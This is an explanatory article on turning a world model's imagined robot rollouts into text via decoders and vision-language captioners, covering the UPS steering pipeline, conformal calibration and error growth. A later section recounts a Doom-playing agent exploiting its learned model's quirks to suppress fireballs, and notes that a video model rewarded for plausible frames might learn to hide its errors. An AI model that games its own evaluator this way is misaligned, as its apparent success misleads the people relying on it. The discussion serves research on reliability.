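# Captioning a World Model's Imagined Futures with Vision-Language Models

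## World models, imagined rollouts and captioners

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given the actions of an agent in it. Robots and game-playing programs use world models to test actions before taking them. The world model predicts where each course of action would lead, a scoring rule rates the outcomes, and the agent acts on the best option. In many current systems the predicted outcomes are vectors, long lists of numbers that people cannot read. A second network can turn these vectors into video frames, and a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and answers in text, can then describe the predicted events in the frames.

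The term "world model" has no single agreed meaning. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes explicit world models, which a program can run forward step by step, from the predictive regularities a large network has learned, which are also loosely called a world model. Captioning needs the explicit kind because it requires a sequence of predicted states to draw.

In *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a real robot arm with two cameras has to pick up a cup. It can lift the cup by the handle, or by putting its fingers inside and gripping the rim. If the instruction is to serve the cup of water to a guest, the arm should use the handle, because gripping the rim would put the gripper in the water. If the instruction mentions oil on the handle, the arm should grip the rim. A useful description of the predicted future therefore has to name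 the part of the cup the robot grasps. "The robot grasps the cup" is true of both futures, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

### Encoder, dynamics and decoder

In a latent world model, an encoder compresses an observation, such as a camera image, into a latent state, which is a vector that summarizes the situation. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A decoder turns a latent state into an image.

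Latent states vary enormously in size, but people can't read either of the two described here. *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) uses 192 numbers to represent a 224 by 224 colour image, which takes about 150,000 numbers to store as pixels. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), whose largest robot world model has 8 billion parameters, keeps a grid of features instead. At the paper's lower resolution, that grid contains roughly half a million numbers per camera view.

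Dreamer, the agent that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, trained on more than 150 tasks, shows how the parts fit together. It uses a recurrent state-space model, a design that Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced for an earlier agent called PlaNet. The latent state at time *t* has a deterministic part *h* and a stochastic part *z*. With *x* for the image, *a* for the action, a hat for anything predicted, and "~" for "drawn at random from this distribution", the components are:

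- Sequence model: *h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *z*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁)
- Encoder: *z*ₜ ~ *q*(*z*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *x*ₜ)
- Dynamics predictor: *ẑ*ₜ ~ *p*(*ẑ*ₜ | *h*ₜ)
- Decoder: *x̂*ₜ ~ *p*(*x̂*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *z*ₜ)

While the robot is receiving camera images, the sequence model updates *h* from the previous state and the last action, and the encoder combines *h* with the new image to produce *z*. When the model predicts future states, it has no new image, so the dynamics predictor produces *ẑ* from *h* alone, and *ẑ* takes the place of *z*. The sequence model then uses *ẑ* and the next action to compute the next *h*, from which the predictor draws the next *ẑ*. This loop can repeat for any number of steps. The resulting sequence of latent states is an imagined rollout, meaning that the robot did not carry out the actions in the real world. Oh reserves "trajectory" for a sequence that comes from real interaction.

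The substitution is reasonable because one term in Dreamer's training objective penalises the divergence between the distribution that the predictor gives from *h* alone and the one that the encoder gives when it also has the image. The penalty stops acting once the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so training tolerates a small mismatch between the two. Even so, in a demonstration with a maze and a four-legged robot, Dreamer received five images and the full list of actions, and predicted the next 45 frames without seeing any more images.

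The model's state needs both a deterministic part, *h*, and a stochastic part, *z*. With only the deterministic part, each action sequence has exactly one future, and the PlaNet experiments link this to planners that exploit the model's mistakes. With only the stochastic part, the model has trouble carrying information across several steps. PlaNet needed both parts on six simulated control tasks, and it did not learn at all without the stochastic one. In the cup example, *h* can carry the fact that the fingers closed on the handle after the hand has hidden it from view, while different draws of *z* can stand for a grip that holds and a grip that slips. Each rollout therefore shows one of several possible futures. Wu, Tian and colleagues kept only the most likely prediction for each candidate action sequence, with each prediction 64 latent states long, so the text would never describe a less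 likely slip.

In Dreamer, the decoder trains together with everything else, and its reconstruction error pushes the latent states to hold enough information to redraw the image. PlaNet's planner chooses actions by scoring latent states directly, without generating images. *V-JEPA 2*, a 2025 world model from Meta, also plans over latent states and needs about 16 seconds per action, while planning by generating pixels takes about 4 minutes under comparable conditions, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026).

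Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) usually have no decoder unless someone adds one, because they learn to predict the encoder's output for the next frame and never reconstruct pixels. For *V-JEPA 2* (2025), researchers trained a frame decoder separately to make the predictions viewable. The planner does not use the images such decoders produce, and Byrd and colleagues label theirs "Diagnostic Only". The RoboJEPA decoder is a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step, and it turns five latent states per second into 20 frames per second. Three of every four frames therefore have no latent state of their own, and the decoder generates the motion in between.

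### From frames to text

Most VLMs combine a vision encoder, a projector and a language model, the layout described in *LRCP* (2026). The vision encoder divides each frame into square patches, typically 14 by 14 pixels, and computes a vector for each. The projector maps those vectors into the space that the language model uses for words, turning them into visual tokens. The language model takes in the visual tokens and the instruction, then generates its answer one token at a time, each conditioned on the frames, the instruction and the answer so far. *Dual-Signal Adaptive KV-Cache Optimization for Long-Form Video Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 576 visual tokens for a frame of 336 by 336 pixels. At that rate, a 64-frame rollout would need nearly 37,000 visual tokens.

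Google's *Media resolution* documentation page describes a setting that caps the number of tokens per image or video for the Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens* notes that sampling one frame per second misses split-second changes, and describes a newer mode that goes back over chosen stretches of video at a higher frame rate. The cup robot acts 15 times per second, so its 64 steps last a little over four seconds, and one frame per second would leave four or five pictures of the whole grasp. The moment when the fingers meet the handle or the rim could easily fall between two of them.

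A VLM in the role of describing decoded frames is a captioner, and its text about one imagined rollout is a narration.

### Why anyone wants text

A chatbot can at least give an answer when asked what it is about to do, but an agent like Dreamer or PlaNet has no language output. It takes in images and puts out motor commands, and Barker and Leonetti (2026), in *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, call the representations in between "unintelligible". In their examples, people need to know beforehand what dose of medicine a hospital robot will give, or which possessions a household robot will throw away when told to clean the room.

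Barker and Leonetti argue that a list of the agent's intended actions would not be enough. If a robot announces that it will "wipe the table", the listener still doesn't know whether it expects objects on the table or what will happen to them. That information is in the rollout's predicted states. Their system learns to translate latent states directly into sentences, which requires matching descriptions of the environment during training. The main appeal of converting the states to images first is that it avoids this requirement, since an off-the-shelf VLM already accepts images.

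For a single rollout, having a person watch the decoded frames may well be better than using a captioner, but planning produces too many rollouts for a person to watch. For every decision, PlaNet evaluates 1,000 candidate action sequences in each of ten rounds, for a total of 10,000 rollouts of 12 steps. At one second per rollout, a viewer would need almost three hours for one decision. CF-JEPA's planner evaluates 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 per planning session. Zholus and colleagues ran more than 50,000 evaluation episodes, with thousands of passes through the model each time it was used to plan.

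Text is quicker to read than video, and a program can search it or pass it to another model for comparison with the instruction. But nobody captions 10,000 rollouts per decision either. Wu, Tian and colleagues drew 100 action plans for the arm and merged them into six before producing any text. Narrations therefore cover only some rollouts, and somebody has to decide how to choose them. How far a rollout counts as the agent's plan also depends on the system. Dreamer uses its rollouts only for training, and when it acts, it samples from a trained network "without lookahead".

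### Three links, three questions

The whole procedure is a chain:

latent states → decoded frames → narration

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) run this chain on a robot in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, with a Gemini model as the captioner. A reader of the final text sees none of the earlier stages. If the narration is "the robot lifts the cup by the handle", whether to believe it depends on three questions.

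1. Does the text match the frames? The frames may show fingers on the rim, and the captioner may have produced "handle" anyway.
2. Do the frames match the latent states? The latent states may carry a rim grasp that the decoder draws as a blur, or as a handle grasp.
3. Do the latent states match what will happen? The model may predict a firm hold on a handle from which the real cup slips.

Which of the three questions matter depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone worried about spilled water needs a yes to all three. Someone who wants to know what the agent's model predicts needs a yes only to the first two, and may be looking for wrong predictions. If the handle is oily and the narration describes a secure lift, the narration shows a gap in the world model only if it is faithful to the model's prediction, which the reader can't tell from the text alone.

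Errors can also cancel out. Suppose the latent states encode a grasp on the rim, but the decoder blurs the fingers and the captioner incorrectly outputs "handle". If the dynamics model was also wrong and the real arm grasps the handle, the caption matches the real outcome even though it misdescribes the prediction. A test that compares the caption only with the real outcome would count this as a success.

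Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in their survey of video models, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*. They separate the world, the video through which someone observes it, and the state that a model represents, which in general differs from the state of the world. They also distinguish temporal coherence, roughly whether neighbouring frames fit together, from consistency in the underlying world. A decoded rollout can run smoothly while the cup's handle drifts from one side to the other. Smooth video is therefore weak evidence on the second question and even weaker evidence on the third.

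A person can test the first question by watching the frames, and the third by having the robot carry out the actions and comparing the result with the prediction. The second is harder to test because there is no real image of a predicted latent state to compare with the decoder's output. Researchers can check how well a decoder reconstructs a real image from its encoded state. The V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA decoders were trained on such encoded states, but drawing a rollout means applying them to predicted states, which may differ in ways that training didn't cover.

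To find out where errors come from, researchers use oracle conditions, which are tests in which one part of the chain receives the true input instead of the predicted one. Wu, Tian and colleagues ran two on the cup task. In the first, the captioner received real camera frames of the grasp instead of decoded ones. Any remaining errors come from the captioner, but an improvement over decoded frames could come from removing the decoder's errors, the prediction errors, or both. In the second, the encoder processed the real future images and passed the result to a VLM that the researchers had fine-tuned to read latent states directly. This removes only the prediction errors, but it doesn't use the decoder, so neither test isolates the decoder's effect. Isolating it would require comparing captions of real images with captions of the same images after they pass through the encoder and decoder,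 and even that would cover only encoded states, not predicted ones.

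## A complete pipeline, from candidate actions to written outcomes

A robot arm that learned a task by imitating people can often do it in several ways, and on a given attempt it may pick the wrong one. Yuan and colleagues trained an arm on 100 demonstrations of putting a green cup into one of two bins. On 20 clear requests for a particular bin, it succeeded seven times. Policy steering is meant to improve the success rate without retraining the policy, the network that turns camera images into motor commands. The policy proposes several action sequences, and another model selects one that fits the request.

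In the version that Yuan and colleagues call uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS), the selection runs on text:

1. The policy samples ten action sequences.
2. DreamerV3, the version of Dreamer described above, predicts where each sequence leads, and its decoder draws the result.
3. The captioner, Gemini 3 Flash, writes one sentence about each imagined rollout.
4. The system merges narrations with the same meaning and adds the option "none of the above".
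5. A second VLM, the verifier, gives each option a probability.
6. Options above a calibrated threshold form a set. If the set holds one action sequence, the robot executes it. If it holds several options, the robot asks the user a question. If it holds only "none of the above", a person takes over the controls.

The cup task runs through this loop twice, once for the grasp and once for the placement. Yuan and colleagues also tested a harder, three-pass task on the real arm, inserting a purple table leg (the "block") into the top left or top right hole of a tabletop. In a third task, which runs in simulation and takes two passes, the arm puts a square nut on a peg with the nut's handle facing left or right.

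### Alternating the policy and the world model

The policy generates actions in short chunks, and after one chunk the ten imagined futures look nearly the same. To get futures that differ enough to describe, UPS alternates the policy with the world model. The policy receives the real camera images and outputs the first chunk. The world model predicts the latent states that follow, and the decoder turns the last one into an image. The policy then receives this image as if it came from the camera and outputs the next chunk. With chunks of *H* actions, *T*/*H* rounds give a sequence of *T* actions.

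This means that an inaccurate decoded image can change the actions in UPS. In a system like CF-JEPA, whose decoder is used only for diagnosis, such an image only misleads the person who looks at it. If the UPS decoder draws a cup slightly to the left of its position in the latent state, the next action chunk will probably reach for the cup where it was drawn. The robot later executes the chosen sequence up to the next verification step, so some of its movements are responses to decoded images.

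The diagram of the procedure also shows the encoder turning each decoded image back into a latent state before the next round of prediction. Any information in the latent state that the decoder leaves out of the image could then be lost, including facts about objects hidden from both cameras. For the nut task, Yuan and colleagues trained the world model on 600 trajectories and then fine-tuned it on 100 more from this alternating scheme. They don't report how much the fine-tuning helped.

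### One frame, one sentence

In the cup task, each camera records at 1920 by 1080 pixels. The system pads and shrinks each image to 256 by 256, and the scene fills only 144 of those rows, so one pixel covers about 56 camera pixels. In simulation, the world model's frames are 64 by 64. The policy expects 96 by 96, so the system enlarges each decoded frame before passing it back to the policy, but this adds no detail. At 64 by 64, a small misalignment between nut and peg may span a pixel or less.

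The prompts limit the text much more than the resolution does. The prompts for the cup and the nut, printed in the appendix, give the captioner a role ("expert Robotic Systems Monitor"), some labelled reference images, and one new image described as the final state of the task. Each image pairs an outside view with the view from the robot's wrist. The captioner must answer in a single sentence.

The cup grasp counts as a success if the wrist view shows only part of the cup's round rim, and as a failure if it shows the complete circle. The placement counts as a success if the cup stands upright in the left or right bin, and as a failure if it lies down or rests on the border. The two reference images for the placement both show successes, one for each bin, so the captioner has only the written rule for recognizing a failure. None of these prompts offers an answer such as "unclear", so the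 captioner has to label even a blurred frame a success or a failure.

Under the nut prompt, the captioner should report that the handle faces left if the nut is on the peg and the gripper is to the left of the peg in the outside view. This rule is reasonable in a real scene because the gripper holds the nut by its handle. But a decoded frame could show the handle pointing away from the gripper, and a captioner that followed the rule would then report the wrong direction.

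So a narration in UPS is closer to a label than a description. It can express "success, left bin", "success, right bin" or "failure", but very little about how the cup got there. Several test requests mention water, such as "move the cup with water into a bin to avoid mess". If the imagined cup tips over on the way but ends up standing in the bin, a captioner that follows the prompt correctly will still report a success.

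The same is true of events that can't happen at all. Suppose that in the middle of a rollout the cup disappears from the gripper and reappears upright in the left bin, or passes through the bin's wall. The final frame shows only a cup standing in the bin, so the right answer to the prompt is "success, left". This is an inference from the prompts, as Yuan and colleagues did not test such cases. A stronger VLM would write the same sentence, because the impossible transition isn't in the input. None of the narration prompts includes a question about drawing artefacts, though some prompts for judging generated video do.

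The main text of the paper instead describes the captioner as translating the whole predicted sequence into a narration. It gives Gemini's "strong video summarization capabilities" as the reason for choosing the model, but the published prompts don't use those capabilities.

### Choosing among sentences

The verifier, Gemini 2.0 Flash, receives the user's request and the list of narrations, but no images. It is instructed to assume that each outcome is exactly as described, so this step does not catch wrong narrations.

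Merging the narrations also removes information. If nine rollouts end with the cup on the border of a bin and one ends with it in the left bin, the verifier gets one sentence for each outcome and can't tell that the good outcome was rare. When nine out of ten similar attempts fail, the tenth may have succeeded because of chance in sampling or a rendering error. Including the number of rollouts for each outcome would at least have given the verifier a reason to suspect this.

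The multiple-choice format comes from *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023). Their robot plans with a language model, and when someone tells it to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, it asks which one. The probability a language model assigns to a whole sentence depends heavily on the sentence's length, and having the model pick a letter instead avoids this problem. Ren and colleagues also added the option "not listed here", but they assumed the arm could carry out any plan the language model wrote. In UPS, the options describe imagined results of the policy's own actions, so "none of the above" can mean that the arm can't do what the user wants, or that ten samples were too few to include the right action.

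When the verifier scores the options directly, it tends to be overconfident. Suppose the user asks for "my dominant-hand side hole" and all ten rollouts put the block in the right-hand hole. A direct question puts almost all the probability on that option, as though left-handed users didn't exist. UPS therefore splits the question into parts. The VLM lists what the user might mean (θ), gives each meaning a probability, and scores the options separately under each meaning:

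*P*(option | request) = Σ over θ of *P*(option | θ) × *P*(θ | request)

If "left" and "right" each get 0.5, and "none of the above" gets 0.9 under "left" and 0.1 under "right", the total for "none of the above" is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. That is high enough to stop the robot from going ahead.

The VLM writes these probabilities out as text. Yuan and colleagues also tried using the model's internal probabilities for the answer letters, but these were often biased towards particular options and gave worse results.

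### How the threshold works

A written score of "0.45" is not guaranteed to mean being right 45% of the time. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that conformal prediction works with any score, however poor. The method measures how low correct answers score on a set of cases where the answers are known, then sets the threshold low enough to include most of them. A poor score leads to large, uninformative sets, but they still contain the correct answer at the chosen rate.

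In UPS, a calibration case is a whole task with several calls to the verifier. With *x*ᵢ for the request and narrations at call *i*, *N* for the number of cases and ε for the tolerated error rate:

- Score of a case: κ = 1 − the lowest *P*(*y* | *x*ᵢ) over all calls *i* and all correct options *y*
- Threshold: *q̂* = the ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest of the *N* scores
- Prediction set: *C*(*x*) = all options *y* with *P*(*y* | *x*) ≥ 1 − *q̂*

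The half-brackets mean rounding up. Yuan and colleagues used 80 cases and a target of 85%, so (80 + 1) × 0.85 = 68.85, and *q̂* is the 69th smallest score.

In an invented example, the request is "put the cup in a bin". At the grasp, the verifier gives the correct option 0.90. At the placement, both bins are acceptable and get 0.45 and 0.40. The lowest of the three numbers is 0.40, so the case scores 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. If the 69th smallest of all 80 scores is 0.62, every option with a probability of at least 0.38 enters the set. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the block task with the three requests and probabilities in the table below. The last column applies the invented cut-off of 0.38.

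| Request | Insertion fails | Back left hole | Back right hole | None of the above | Result at 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back left corner | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.05 | Robot inserts on the left |
| Dominant-hand side | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.15 | Robot asks: left or right? |
| Front left hole | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.87 | Person takes over |

The result in the middle row is sensitive to *q̂*. If *q̂* were 0.60, the cut-off would be 0.40, the right-hand hole would be excluded, and the robot would insert the block on the left without asking.

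The real thresholds for the cup and the nut must lie in this region. The score was between 0.5 and 0.7 in nearly all the ambiguous calibration cases and below 0.5 in nearly all the others. The 69th of 80 scores therefore falls among the ambiguous cases, which puts the cut-off between 0.3 and 0.5.

Taking the lowest probability over the whole task accounts for later calls depending on earlier choices. Taking it over all the correct options is stricter than the rule of Ren and colleagues, who only require the set to contain at least one acceptable option. The stricter rule has the robot offer the user both bins, while their rule could leave it with a single bin that the user didn't want.

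### What 85% means with 80 cases

The set is guaranteed to contain every correct option with a probability of at least 85%, provided that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. The 85% figure is an average over all kinds of requests. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a method with 90% coverage that is always right for 90% of people and always wrong for the other 10%.

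In UPS, ten of the 80 calibration cases for the cup were clear requests for which none of the imagined placements did what the user asked. That is 12.5%, less than the 15% error allowance, so a verifier could miss every one of them and still meet the target. These are the cases in which the robot most needs to stop. Yuan and colleagues report coverage separately for clear, ambiguous and impossible requests, and it is 85% or more with their scoring method. But the cup test contained only five failed placements of this kind, so a single case changes their coverage by 20 percentage points.

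The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the true coverage for any one set may be higher or lower. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of the true coverage as Beta(*N* + 1 − *l*, *l*), with *l* = (*N* + 1)ε rounded down. For UPS this is Beta(69, 12), with a mean of 85% and a standard deviation of about 4 points. With 80 cases, one can be 99% sure only that coverage is at least about 75%. With the 400 cases that Ren and colleagues used, the same calculation gives about 81%, and they tightened their threshold to make up the difference. Yuan and colleagues write that they follow this stricter form of the guarantee, but the threshold formula they print does not include this correction.

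The test requests were also fairly close to the calibration requests. For the cup and the block, they came from the same list of sentences, with new rollouts. Only the nut test used sentences that were not used in calibration. The guarantee would not cover a user who phrases requests very differently.

### Results on the three tasks

Each test had 40 trials, 20 with clear requests and 20 with ambiguous ones, so one trial changes the success rate for its request type by five percentage points. The main comparison is with FOREWARN, the system from the cup-handle experiments of Wu, Tian and colleagues. It also chooses among narrations, but it has no calibrated threshold and asks no clarifying questions. The table gives success rates for clear requests first, then ambiguous ones.

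| System | Cup | Block | Nut (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% / 35% | 30% / 30% | 45% / 25% |
| FOREWARN | 80% / 50% | 65% / 40% | 65% / 25% |
| UPS with questions | 85% / 65% | 70% / 55% | 60% / 55% |
| UPS with questions and retraining | 90% / 80% | 75% / 70% | 70% / 65% |

On clear requests, most of the gain comes from choosing among narrated futures. FOREWARN already more than doubles the policy's success with the cup and the block, so the narrations must contain usable information about how an action sequence will turn out. Calibration changes those results by only one trial, up or down. It helps on ambiguous requests, where FOREWARN has to guess between two bins and succeeds half the time, while UPS asks a person. This improvement is useful, but it is evidence about when the robot should ask and has little bearing on whether the narrations are accurate.

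FOREWARN's success rate on ambiguous nut requests is uncertain. The results chart shows 25%, but a breakdown in the appendix lists no successes. The gain from calibration on that task is therefore either 30 or 55 percentage points.

The method in the last row of the table also learns from people. When the set contains only "none of the above", a person steers the arm, and a small extra network learns the difference between the person's movements and the policy's. In the next round, this network can adjust half of the ten samples, and during imagination it also uses decoded frames. People intervened less than with two standard methods for collecting corrections. For the cup, they intervened in an average of 6% of a trajectory's steps, compared with 10% and 16% for the standard methods, counting each question as one step.

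The breakdown for the cup also includes how often the robot executed an action that then failed. On ambiguous requests, this happened in 40% of trials with FOREWARN, 10% with UPS, and 20% with UPS after retraining. These failures are probably the closest the results come to a count of narrations that didn't come true, since the verifier had accepted a sentence and the arm then did something else. But the count would also include failures where the verifier picked the wrong sentence, or where there was a slip that the world model could not have predicted.

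### What the guarantee takes for granted

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the main limit is that they "assumed the imaginations from world model always match future outcomes" and that the narrations are correct and complete. The 85% applies to the choice among the sentences, assuming the sentences are true.

The guarantee therefore covers none of the three links between the narration and the real outcome, and calibration may not detect errors in them. For the calibration set, someone marked which options were correct for each request, and by the appendix's definition, a case is impossible when no narration achieves the instruction. If the captioner outputs "left bin" for a cup in the right bin, an annotator working from the narrations would mark that option as correct for a user who wants the left bin. The verifier would also accept it, and the case would count as covered.

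A simple bound shows how much errors in prediction, drawing or narration could lower the 85% figure. Let *p* be the share of cases with at least one such error. The chance that the set is right and the text is also true is then at least 1 − 0.15 − *p*, which is the best lower bound without further assumptions. If *p* is 20%, the bound is 65%. Wu, Tian and colleagues measured narration accuracy in their own experiments, but Yuan and colleagues report no value for *p* or for any of the error rates that contribute to it.

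They treat the final success rate on the cup, 85% averaged over both kinds of request, as support for their theorem. The averages are lower for the block (72.5%) and the nut (67.5%), which they attribute to the current world model's difficulty in simulating precise contact. That is plausible, but a justified call for help counts as correct in the theorem and as a non-success in the table. In the nut trials after retraining, 15% ended in justified calls for help, 7.5% ended in unnecessary ones, and in 10% the robot executed a failing action. So a good part of the gap comes from what the arm couldn't do, and the match between the cup's 85% and the theorem's 85% is weaker support than it looks.

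*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory, drops the assumption about the world model's predictions. It describes a robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same motion can serve the egg properly or flip it over, depending on things the robot can't observe, such as the amount of oil. A narration of one rollout would mention only one of these outcomes. For each action, the method searches for the worst plausible next latent state, then picks the action whose worst case is best. Conformal prediction sets how far the search may go from the model's own prediction. The search also excludes latent states unlike those in the training data, because a world model can give high probability to physically impossible states. On a real arm, the method raised the success rate from 35% to 70%.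 The search runs entirely on latent states, so its calibration doesn't cover errors by a decoder or a captioner.

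## From latent states to frames: what the decoder loses and invents

A decoder renders whatever latent states it receives, so an error in the frames may come from the predicted states rather than the decoder. The assumption behind UPS, that imagined rollouts match real outcomes, becomes less likely to hold with each predicted step, and even less likely when a planner picks the highest-scoring rollout.

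### How prediction errors grow

An imagined rollout is open-loop: no new image corrects it, so an error at step 1 carries over into step 2. Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε, and the dynamics stretch an existing error by a factor of at most *L* per step. After *k* steps, the error is at most:

ε × (1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ᵏ⁻¹)

For the 64-step rollouts of the cup-handle task, this gives just under 10ε if *L* is 0.9, 64ε if *L* is 1, and almost 4,500ε if *L* is 1.1. Real tasks mix these cases. A cup that falls into a bin ends up at the bottom regardless of exactly where it started, so small errors shrink. During a grasp, small errors can become very large because a difference of a few millimetres determines whether the cup is picked up. A low average error therefore doesn't show that a rollout predicts the grasp correctly.

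The bound also assumes that the error per step stays below ε when the model takes its own output as input, and training only on real states gives no reason to expect this. Zholus and colleagues therefore trained RoboJEPA with two equally weighted losses, one for single steps from real encoded frames and one for rollouts that feed the model its own predictions. The model also uses only the last eight time steps, so its input history is never longer in a long rollout than in training. Cui, Arnaud and colleagues (2026) alternated between similar losses when training another robot world model in *DREAMSTEER*. On recordings from outside the training data, that model's latent error still rose gradually with rollout length.

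Larger models make smaller errors. Zholus and colleagues decoded rollouts of the same recorded episode from models with 0.3, 2 and 8 billion parameters, and the larger models preserved objects and contacts markedly better. All three used the same encoder and decoder, so the improvement must come from the predicted states. The researchers also fitted prediction error to training compute *C* with the curve *A* · *C*^(α − γ ln *C*) + *E*, where *E* is the error that more compute cannot remove.

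Some errors are already present at the first step, because a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) includes tests in which a simulated pole on a cart starts from identical pixels but opposite velocities, so the true motions diverge. A latent state computed from that one image is the same in both cases, so the model predicts the same future for both, and at least one prediction must be wrong.

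### Why the best-scoring rollout is often too good

A rollout's score is its true value plus an error, so a planner that picks the highest score favours overrated plans as well as good ones. If all the candidates are equally good in reality, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the top scorer of ten will on average score about 1.5σ above its true value, and the top scorer of 1,000 about 3.2σ above. If the candidates' true values also vary, with standard deviation τ, error accounts on average for a share σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the winner's lead over the average candidate, which is half when σ and τ are equal.

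The effect can be much stronger when an agent trains inside the model, because it can search for the model's mistakes over many rounds. In the classic example, from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), an agent had to survive in a scene from the video game Doom, in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs. The world model learned from 10,000 recordings of random play to predict the next latent state and whether the agent would die. A controller with 1,088 parameters then trained entirely on these predictions.

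In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. When a fireball did start to form, the agent could move in a way that put it out, which isn't possible in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes such an agent as optimizing against the quirks of a neural network. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller received the model's hidden state as input, which made it easier to find actions that manipulated that state.

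To fix this, they made the learned game more random by raising a sampling temperature. The table shows average survival in time steps, with a maximum of 2,100. Random play scored 210 in the real game.

| Temperature | Learned game | Real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

In the first row, at a temperature of 0.10, the model predicted no fireballs whatever the agent did, so almost any policy would have scored nearly perfectly. This is a simpler explanation for the result than extreme exploitation. At 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one, and the agent did better in reality than in training. A learned model is therefore not always too optimistic, but finding out whether it is requires comparing it with the real environment.

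Frames helped in this case because they showed the dying fireballs. A caption that mentioned the fireballs would have been a good warning. A caption of the final frame alone, which is what UPS calls for, would have included only the fact that the agent was alive.

### Failed grasps that end in success

Robot world models can be too optimistic even without a planner, because they are trained mostly on successful demonstrations. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes a typical error in which the gripper misses an object but the object rises with it anyway. The paper's model, also called DreamTrue, generates video directly. It predicts the next 100 frames for three cameras from the first camera images, an instruction and a sequence of arm movements.

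To measure the bias, Li and colleagues ran four robot policies in a simulator on three two-armed tasks: hitting a block with a hammer, handing over a block, and placing a pair of shoes. Of 240 attempts, 96 succeeded and 144 failed. DreamTrue and an earlier model, Ctrl-World, then generated videos from the same movements. People judged whether the task succeeded in each video without knowing which model had produced it.

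Ctrl-World showed 26 of the 144 failures as successes, and DreamTrue showed 12. Across 24 combinations of task, policy and visual setting, the average error in the success rate was 12.92 percentage points for Ctrl-World and 7.08 for DreamTrue. Each combination had ten attempts, so DreamTrue was off by less than one attempt on average. DreamTrue's training data included recordings from the same simulator, which may explain part of its lead. Overall, DreamTrue predicted 97 successes against 96 real ones, but only because its 12 false successes nearly balanced 11 missed ones. This balance helps when comparing policies, but it doesn't help someone reading the narration of a single rollout.

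These error rates would matter a great deal in a system like UPS, which samples ten action sequences. Suppose all ten would fail in reality, and each has an independent 18% chance of looking like a success, which is Ctrl-World's rate. There is then an 86% chance that at least one rollout shows a success. At DreamTrue's rate of 8%, the chance is 57%. Errors within one scene are probably correlated, which would lower both figures.

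The problem is worse when successes are rare. In the simulator test, 76% of the successes that Ctrl-World showed were real, as were 88% of those that DreamTrue showed. If a robot succeeded in only 10% of its attempts and the models' error rates stayed the same, these shares would fall to about 35% and 54%.

DreamTrue's training was meant to reduce this bias. Li and colleagues altered the end points of recorded arm movements, which made some grasps miss, and had the model generate videos of the new movements. No real video existed for comparison, so they trained a VLM to detect visible defects and used its scores as a reward. On 160 altered movements, human raters found implausible interactions in 48.12% of the videos before this training and 6.25% after it. The rates for two competing models, GE-Sim 2.0 and Genie Envisioner, were 7.5% and 54%.

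Rewarding a model for frames that look right could in principle train it to produce frames that conceal its errors. For instance, it might draw the gripper closing on the object when the commanded movement would miss. A measure of how closely the drawn gripper follows the commanded path did not get worse, which is evidence against this particular failure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that when contact is hidden from the cameras, the reward may still favour an interaction that looks plausible but is physically wrong.

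A related problem arises when comparing candidate plans. As *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) explains, a slight difference in how a gripper approaches a cube can decide whether it grasps the cube, misses it or pushes it away, yet current models often generate similar outcomes for all three. So if ten plans get identical narrations, the plans may lead to the same result, or the model may be ignoring the differences between them.

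The paper's remedy is to add known random disturbances to a robot's actions during data collection, then train the model so that its videos respond to these disturbances as strongly as the real recordings do. For one model, DreamDojo, this raised the correlation between success rates in generated videos and on a real arm from 0.47 to 0.79. The results also show that image quality is a poor guide to this correlation. On a two-armed robot, DreamDojo without the new training produced better-looking video than another model, Cosmos3, did with it (183 against 257 on a standard distance between generated and real video, where lower is better). But DreamDojo's success rates correlated less closely with those on the real robot (0.33 against 0.69).

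### Decoders that train with the world model

In Dreamer, the decoder's errors shape the latent state. *Learning to Model the World With Language* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2024) presents Dynalang, an agent built on the same design. Its image loss is the squared difference between the decoded and real images, summed over all pixels, so every pixel counts equally, whatever it shows.

An object of 4 by 4 pixels in a frame of 64 by 64, the frame size in the UPS nut task, covers 16 of 4,096 pixels, or about 0.4%. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the object differs from the background by 0.5, leaving the object out adds 16 × 0.5² = 4 to the total squared error. The total is about the same if the object is perfect and every other pixel is wrong by 0.03, about 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Correcting a faint error in the table's colour can therefore reduce the total about as much as learning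 to draw the nut.

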